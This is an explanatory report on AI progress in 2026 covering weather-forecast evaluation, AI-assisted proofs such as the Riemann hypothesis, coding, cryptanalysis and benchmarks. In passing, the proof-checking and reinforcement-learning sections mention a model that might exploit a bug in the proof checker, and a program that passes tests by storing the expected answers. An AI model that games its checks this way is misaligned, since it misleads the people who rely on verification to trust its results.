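Lowry (2026) describes the outcome in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, based on work by HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leaving the NHC. Three days ahead, DeepMind's forecast was within a few hours of the actual landfall time and came closest to the location. The European and US physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service came second, far ahead of the physics-based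 systems.

A single storm is weak evidence, and journalists are more likely to write about the storms where AI did well, so the season's averages are a better guide. Still, the choice of model can matter a lot in a single storm. People in Destin would have prepared for Isaias a day late if they had relied on the physics-based ensembles.

The other AI models fell furthest behind on wind speed. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks better than the official forecast did, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls the model's intensity forecasts "a total flop". They were no better than a simple baseline because it greatly underestimated strong storms.

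Poor intensity forecasts were not a problem with AI in general, since DeepMind's model beat the baseline and ECMWF's physics-based model did not. At two days in the Atlantic, the average error was 12.3 knots for DeepMind's model, 22.9 for the baseline and 24.3 for the physics-based model. DeepMind's model probably did better because it had extra training on cyclone records. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut its own AI model's intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, but the correction did not yet apply to the ensemble that forecasters mostly use.

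### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Forecast accuracy averaged over a season or a year mostly reflects ordinary weather. A learned model might do well on this measure by blending situations from its training data, but fail on weather more extreme than anything in that data. Physics-based models should have less trouble, since their equations hold at 45 °C as well as at 35 °C.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. They then collected every case from 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. The 2020 set had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many from neighbouring cells in the same heatwave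 or storm.

Across all of 2020's weather, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi beat the physics-based model HRES at most forecast ranges. But on record-breaking weather, HRES beat GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, at almost every range. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the models had difficulty forecasting values much beyond the most extreme in their training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

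### Why good forecasts look too low on extreme days

The statistical objection to this study is that judging forecasts only on the days that turned out hottest makes even a perfectly calibrated forecast look biased. Suppose a model forecasts 38 °C on 1,000 days, and the actual temperatures are normally distributed around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. About 23 of those days will reach 42 °C, and on each of them the forecast will be at least 4 degrees too low. On days that reach 43 °C, it will be at least 5 degrees too low, so the apparent bias grows with the heat.

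Suppose a rival model forecasts 42 °C on all 1,000 days. Its typical (root-mean-square) error on the 23 hot days is 1.0 degrees, compared with 4.8 for the calibrated forecast. Over all 1,000 days, its error is 4.5 degrees, compared with 2.0 for the calibrated forecast. Scoring only the extreme days therefore strongly favors the worse model. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because such scoring rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

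The problem especially affects the AI models in Zhang's study. A network that learns to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which may be extreme. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average would fall further short on more extreme days. The growing errors alone are therefore not evidence of a ceiling.

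But the example does not fully explain why HRES did better. If a single physics-based run were unbiased and used the same information as the AI models, it would be as likely to fall below 38 °C as above it, and on the 42-degree days it would do no better than forecasting the average. So HRES must either forecast extremes too often or contain useful information that the AI models lack.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran other checks. In one, they selected cases by whether the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still did better. They also compared how many records each model correctly predicted at a given rate of false alarms, and HRES again did better.

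Two papers by Tobias Biegert and co-authors reached different conclusions by changing the scoring. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) first converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities, based on what had happened after similar forecasts. For example, if days forecast to reach 38 °C often reach 42 °C, a forecaster who knows this can still issue a warning. The paper then scored the probabilities given to values above the record, including on days when no record was broken. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and range tested. These scores measure how useful a forecast could be after correction. Because the correction used the same data as the test, they are an upper limit on what a weather service would get.

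The October paper is more revealing, partly because Zhang is a co-author. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 2022 forecasts from HRES and three AI models, all run from the same starting conditions and checked against the same data. HRES did best when only the observed records were scored. When the score also counted false alarms, HRES came last at longer ranges. The paper's counts for heat records explain the difference.

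| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, so exaggeration probably explains some of its success on heat. It forecast cold and wind records at about the right rate, so its lead on observed records of those kinds is harder to dismiss. The alternative score is also skewed, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A hospital preparing for a heatwave might want the opposite weighting. When the researchers assessed informativeness separately from calibration, the four models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about extremes.

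### Ensembles on record heat

A fairer comparison uses models that give probabilities, because it avoids comparing an average with a single run. In *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026), Zhang and Engelke said they expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with extremes. Two October papers tested this, and neither found the AI models worse overall on heat.

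Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The score penalizes both misses and false alarms, and forecasters cannot expect to improve it by exaggerating probabilities. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 24% and GenCast by 21%.

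Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London in July 2022, all of the physics-based forecasts were too low even 12 hours ahead. A simple, standard statistical correction removed much of this error. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, although its Brier score was still worse.

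The size of the AI advantage also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather are both reconstructions. For 2022, ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records and the operational estimate about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues found a clear AI lead against the operational estimate and a mixed result against ERA5, so they also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was still ahead, by 10% at three days and 19% half a day later, when it was daytime over most land. It missed about half of the station records, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. The station results are the most persuasive because neither kind of model was trained directly on station data, and they show a smaller lead than the headline figures.

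Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the old records, measuring the margin in standard deviations of the local year-to-year variation in a month's most extreme values. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18–34% at the old heat record, and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. On its face, this larger lead beyond the record is evidence against a ceiling on the AI forecasts.

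Most of that gain came from days when nothing extreme happened. At the more extreme threshold, the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the AI models gained by raising fewer false alarms. Heat that extreme occurred in only 28 cases, each a single grid cell at one time. WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on those cases, but the 38-degree problem applies to this figure too, because it comes from selecting extreme days.

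The AI models did less well on wind. Some lost their advantage in long-range forecasts and for winds far beyond the record, and a small version of GenCast was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout. When the researchers repeated the older comparison of single forecasts, changing the reference data reversed the ranking on temperature. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors whichever reference data they used. The original study's conclusion is therefore better supported for wind than for heat.

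### Local records and unfamiliar weather

Weather that sets a local record may still resemble examples in a model's training data, which covers the whole planet. A temperature unprecedented in one valley may be common a few hundred kilometres away, and the data may include many instances of the same arrangement of pressure and wind. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier finding that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the rainfall resembled past extremes in other regions. The protein programs similarly succeed with targets that have familiar relatives. In both cases the system applies known patterns to a new example, which is useful but less demanding than working out something unlike anything in the data.

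A stricter test would remove a whole class of events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it could still forecast them. Zhang and colleagues report that FourCastNet, another learned model, forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms. Learned models can evidently forecast heat somewhat beyond the local record, but they may still need examples of the kind of event they are forecasting.

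These results don't test breadth across fields, because all of the models are specialised. ECMWF's AI model could predict where a hurricane would go but not how strong it would be, so even within weather, ability in one task did not guarantee ability in a closely related one. Weather also suits AI unusually well because it has decades of consistent data and a clear measure of success. The results support the claim that neural networks are a general method, since similar kinds of network now predict both proteins and storms. But developers had to train a separate system for each, and the weather models needed about 40 years of global records to learn a single field.

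## Mathematics, software, cryptography and physics: answers that can be checked

Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is written, whereas forecasters have to wait for the weather. Programmers can run a program, and codebreakers can see whether a deciphered message makes sense. General-purpose models now produce most of the notable AI results in these fields, and in 2026 they began to settle famous open problems.

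### How a computer checks an answer

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. Factoring 8,051 may take many trial divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that it equals 83 × 97.

Long proofs are harder to check because mathematicians write them in ordinary language and leave out steps that an expert could fill in. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, allows no gaps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and states that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). Lean accepts this equation only if a rule of arithmetic or an earlier theorem justifies it. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

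The kernel itself could have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen a model do this unless someone told it to, but he still wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

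People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they care about, because a proof checker cannot do this for them. They have already done so for the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

Software tests give weaker assurance than proofs. A test suite runs a program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. A sorting program that passes 1,000 tests may still fail on the next list, whereas a proof can cover every possible list.

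A deciphered message can be more convincing than it looks. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows about 2⁸⁸ different keys. Most strings of letters are not English, and this redundancy amounts to roughly 3.2 bits per letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how to estimate the length at which only one key is likely to give a sensible reading:

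88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

A decipherment that makes sense of a whole page is therefore almost certainly right. A codebook with a separate symbol for each of a thousand words allows many more possible readings, so it takes a longer text to rule out one that makes sense only by chance.

### Checked answers as a training signal

Developers can also use a checker to train a model by reinforcement learning. In Go, the rules decide who won, and AlphaZero learned from that result. In mathematics, Lean can decide whether a proof is valid. The model writes *N* attempts at a problem, and each attempt *y*ᵢ gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. In one common method, training then moves the parameters θ in this direction:

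(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇θ log *p*θ(*y*ᵢ)

Here *r̄* is the average reward and *p*θ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the attempt. The last factor is the change in the parameters that would make the attempt more likely. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, *r̄* is 0.125, so each success has a weight of +0.875 and each failure has a weight of −0.125. The model becomes more likely to write proofs like the two that worked.

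If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve occasionally. They also need a good checker, because a program could pass a test suite by storing the expected answers, and training would reward that trick as much as a real solution. Lean leaves much less room for tricks, but someone has to translate the problems into its language first.

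### Two years at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, general-purpose models quickly replaced specialised ones. In 2024 DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's search and practice, and wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

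A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold-medal level with 35 points. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit, and human markers graded the proofs. At least for contest problems, the models did not need the special design of 2024, which had relied on Lean and a separate system for geometry.

### The Riemann hypothesis

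Research problems are harder, because nobody knows whether existing techniques can solve them. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum works only for some values of *s*, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to almost all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. According to the hypothesis, all those other points have real part ½. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be, and a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is wrong by roughly √*x* at most, or about 100 million for the 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶.

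In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an employee had told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey it, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

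On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matched the one in Mathlib, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. One of the checkers took only about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

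It is harder to say how much of the proof was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He says he was working on a way to combine two very different ideas that already appeared together in a simplified setting. He says he guided the work to the right full-scale version of that setting, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so another company's model also contributed.

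The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that its need for an exceptional mathematician to steer it counts against calling it generally intelligent. He is right that the proof took more than asking Claude to solve the problem. But Alpöge also credits Claude with ideas he found astonishing, so by his account Claude contributed insight as well as routine work.

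### Fluids and four-dimensional spheres

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September involved much less visible guidance. The problem concerns the equations for a fluid's velocity **u** and pressure *p*:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∆**u** + **f**,  ∇ · **u** = 0

The second term on the left describes how the flow carries itself along, which can concentrate motion in a small space. The term with ν, the viscosity, smooths the motion out, and **f** is an outside force. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether viscosity always keeps a three-dimensional flow smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster.

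OpenAI had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The run grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

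Before the agents started, however, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI began only after hearing of the pair's progress. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. A log of the agents' work would therefore not be enough to determine how much humans contributed, because some human help may have reached the models through training.

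On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question in topology, the study of shapes under stretching and bending. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the "exotic" spheres that the model constructed, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof.

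### Hundreds of problems from one prompt each

Most of OpenAI's mathematical results needed far less effort than Navier–Stokes. On 6 October the company released papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (Slashdot, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that nearly all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of computing, or very roughly $100–1,000, per result. The model fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Of the proofs, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

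Outsiders could do something similar with publicly released models. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, wryly describes the procedure as pasting in a problem published by a respected mathematician, perhaps adding a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two.

People still contributed the questions and most of the techniques. The mathematician Roman Sauer noticed that two of OpenAI's solutions used a technique from his own papers, on problems he considered as far apart as they could be. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called both solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also make many of their discoveries by applying a known technique in an unexpected area.

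When humans and AI collaborate more closely, it can be impossible to divide the credit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a benchmark of unsolved problems, counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if AI clearly supplied the core ideas. It declined to count one joint solution after an author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning.

### Counting the most-discussed problems

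Announced successes are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds, because failures rarely make news. Until the summer of 2026, AI's best-known results were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, and many of those problems are obscure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the main online list between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier without the list's curator knowing. A model can therefore look impressive on such a list by finding a forgotten paper.

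OpenAI's release provides a better denominator. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a little over 9% of the total. But OpenAI chose the problems, and the figure covers only one model with a limited amount of computing.

The best count so far starts from a list of problems that doesn't depend on AI's successes or a company's choices. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for one year was four. The increase is far too large to explain by a lucky choice of problems.

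The count includes work by people with heavy AI assistance as well as work by AI, so it measures what people and AI achieve together. Famous problems also overlap, so 32 resolved problems may represent fewer than 32 separate breakthroughs. For example, a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis also settles a well-known question about "Siegel zeros". And papers mention a problem often when many other results depend on it, which favours fields such as number theory over fields whose questions have no famous names.

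The figure is lower for another ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which had language models judge which problem in each pair was more important. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release alone included proofs for 90 of the 500.

djbinder also examined the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A conjecture about all objects of some kind fails if a single object breaks the rule, and a computer can hunt for such an object by trial and error, much as a chess program hunts for a move. Events in July encouraged the suspicion. Within a week, as The Algorithmic Bridge recounts, two people announced that long-standing conjectures were false, one of them 153 years old. The Navier–Stokes and Poincaré results were disproofs too.

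Across the 300 most-mentioned problems, however, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share for AI in OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372. OpenAI's results probably make up much of djbinder's sample, so the two figures are not independent. But neither supports the idea that AI succeeds by searching for counterexamples while people work out arguments.

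### Software, cryptography, physics and old ciphers

General-purpose models have made similar advances in software. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure in its title from the company's securities filing, and also reports that the volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Volume is a poor measure of value, because a model can write long programs where short ones would do, and engineers still direct and review the work. Benchmarks measure whether the code works. On Amazon's coding test, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% of the tasks and Amazon's new model, Ergo, passed 65%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon had no reason to inflate a competitor's score, so Claude's result is credible.

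In cryptography, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it cuts an attacker's work to its square root, for example from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

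For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues collected 50 calculations from research in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The calculations were unpublished, so the model could not have found the answers in its training data. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The check was weaker than Lean's because it relied on answers that people had worked out, and several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right because the experts had made mistakes. The problems were also well defined, so the test did not measure the ability to choose which calculation to do, which is a large part of a physicist's job.

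The old ciphers come closest to a test that nobody designed for AI. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that an engineer, Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people using AI had cracked most of it since mid-September. Nobody had the solutions, so they were not in any training data. A solver needs to know languages, history and handwriting conventions as well as codes, so this is better evidence of breadth than another mathematical proof would be.

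### Does progress depend on cheap checking?

AI may have advanced so far in these fields only because answers there are easy to check. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the related possibility that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

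Easily checked answers are not enough by themselves for AI to do well at a task. Five of the six Millennium problems that OpenAI tried in September were still unsolved after its run, although a proof of any of them would have been as easy to check as the one it found. StarCraft matches and predicted protein structures are also easy to score, yet language models still write weak StarCraft programs and predict protein structures poorly without databases. Developers may not have trained their models much on these tasks, but in that case good results would take training as well as a checker.

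It is less clear whether models need answers that are easy to check. Some evidence from mathematics suggests that they don't, at least while they are solving a problem. The Olympiad models of 2025 wrote proofs in English that no program could reliably mark. The Navier–Stokes agents reached their solution before the translation into Lean began, and more than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean certificate. The models may have learned to reason on problems with checkable answers and then applied the skill to proofs in English, which would be a kind of transfer, though only within mathematics. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, reported in November that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

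In an earlier conversation published by Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had not really solved problems that required creativity, and that their abilities were uneven even within mathematics. Sauer's reaction to the October results suggests that models have since solved such problems. The solution of the Riemann hypothesis also weakens the objection that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to be easy for it. People had named the hypothesis as the great test for decades, and few expected a solution soon. Just before the announcement, the likely date of a solution on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2035.

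The parts of mathematics that are hard to score give the objection its clearest support. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, as well as know that it is. Days after the Riemann proof came out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Without this understanding, others can also do less with the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but expected uses to follow once people or AI models had understood the new ideas in them.

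Five days after the original 17-million-line proof, someone posted a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed was correct. A computer can count lines and check that a shorter proof still works, so a model can practise shortening proofs much as it practises finding them. No program can yet score how well a proof explains its theorem.

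## Language, vision and hearing: benchmark tests

No program can reliably tell whether a summary is fair or why a person in a photograph looks worried. Researchers mostly test AI on language, pictures and sound with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. They now run most of these tests on general-purpose models, and may test the same model on a contract, an engineering drawing and a video.

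### How researchers build and score a benchmark

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested inferences that people make at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Annotators picked photographs and silent video clips. For each one, they wrote a question, a correct answer and a list of points that any answer must contain. Over three rounds, reviewers removed questions that needed special knowledge, could be answered by looking closely at the picture, or had more than one reasonable answer. They kept 522 of the 3,466 draft questions.

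The simplest scoring rule is an exact match between the system's answer and the correct one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers need a human or another language model to mark them. Guo's team had Claude Opus 5 mark the answers, and an answer counted only if it contained every required point. Models from two other companies marked a sample of the same answers and agreed with Claude more than 95% of the time. Claude did not favour its own answers.

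A score on a limited number of questions is partly luck. For a system that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the test, with 53.6% on 522 questions and a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points either way. Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 44.6%, is therefore probably real, but a lead of two points could easily be due to chance.

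The researchers asked 20 people to answer the same questions in their own words, and they got 93.1% right. The reviewers had kept only questions with an answer they all agreed on, which pushed this figure up, and people would surely disagree more about everyday scenes. Still, people found the answers to these questions clear, while even the best of the 25 models tested failed nearly half the time and most failed more than 60% of the time. The models couldn't guess much from the wording, since GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% without the pictures.

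### Reading, translation and writing

AI caught up with people on the older reading tests some time ago. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, among the benchmarks where the best models match or beat people. The top 15 models of early 2026 all scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

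Models can also find things in very long texts. In one test, a model has to find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 96.3% on texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens (words or parts of words), which is as long as several books. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 73.8%. Understanding a book is harder than finding a passage in it, and models have done less well on questions that require combining information from all over a long document.

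Translation is hard to score because a sentence can have many good translations. A common automatic score, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words in the system's version also appear in a human translation. A good translation that uses different words gets a lower score, so BLEU is more useful for comparing similar systems than for deciding whether a translation is good.

For writing, the usual solution is to ask readers. A website called the Arena shows a visitor two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns thousands of votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the chance that a reader prefers model A is:

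*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had an Arena rating of 1,503 and OpenAI's had 1,481. By the Arena's rating formula, readers would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time. Readers may also prefer a wrong answer because it is longer or more polished. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, which found that extra data from Arena-style votes improves a model's results on tests derived from the Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training to suit Arena voters.

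### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine which could pass for a person in conversation should count as thinking. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes an experiment in which each participant had two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then had to pick the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Both models had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona.

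Earlier models had done less well. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes a public online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54% and 67%. In both tests, judges decided whether a single conversation partner was human, so the percentages are not comparable with those of 2025.

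The weaker scores from 2025 show that the test does not measure general ability. Participants took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21%. Yet GPT-4o could write programs and translate between dozens of languages, while ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions. In the 2023 experiment, participants said they had judged mainly by language style and by social and emotional traits. GPT-4.5's results show that it was good at imitating a person in a short chat, which matters for fraud, but they reveal little about what else it could do.

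### Pictures, documents and video

Object recognition was the first great success of modern neural networks. On ImageNet, which tests whether a system can name the object in a photograph, AI passed the human score years ago. But a model that can name objects may be unable to count them. Roboflow's *Gemini 2.5 Pro vs Gemma 4 26B A4B* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 93.8 for identifying objects, 52.7 for counting them and 33.7 for drawing boxes around them.

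Newer models read screens and documents much better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% at finding the right item on a screenshot, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its transcriptions of printed string quartet scores rated 0.84, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.19 for the earlier model's. GPT-6 Astra also scored 53.6% on Guo's test, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.0%, so vision seems to have improved more broadly, although extra training on sheet music might explain the jump in transcription.

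Professional work with pictures is harder. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes 200 tasks in which an agent gets files such as architectural drawings or clinical scans and must produce a report, spreadsheet or marked-up image. Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026, meeting 57% of the harder criteria by weight. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, and a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%. More tool use did not reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same.

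Video adds the difficulty of following events over time. The table shows part of the results on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, as percentages.

| | All questions | Images | Video | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 47.2 | 34.8 | 40.0 |

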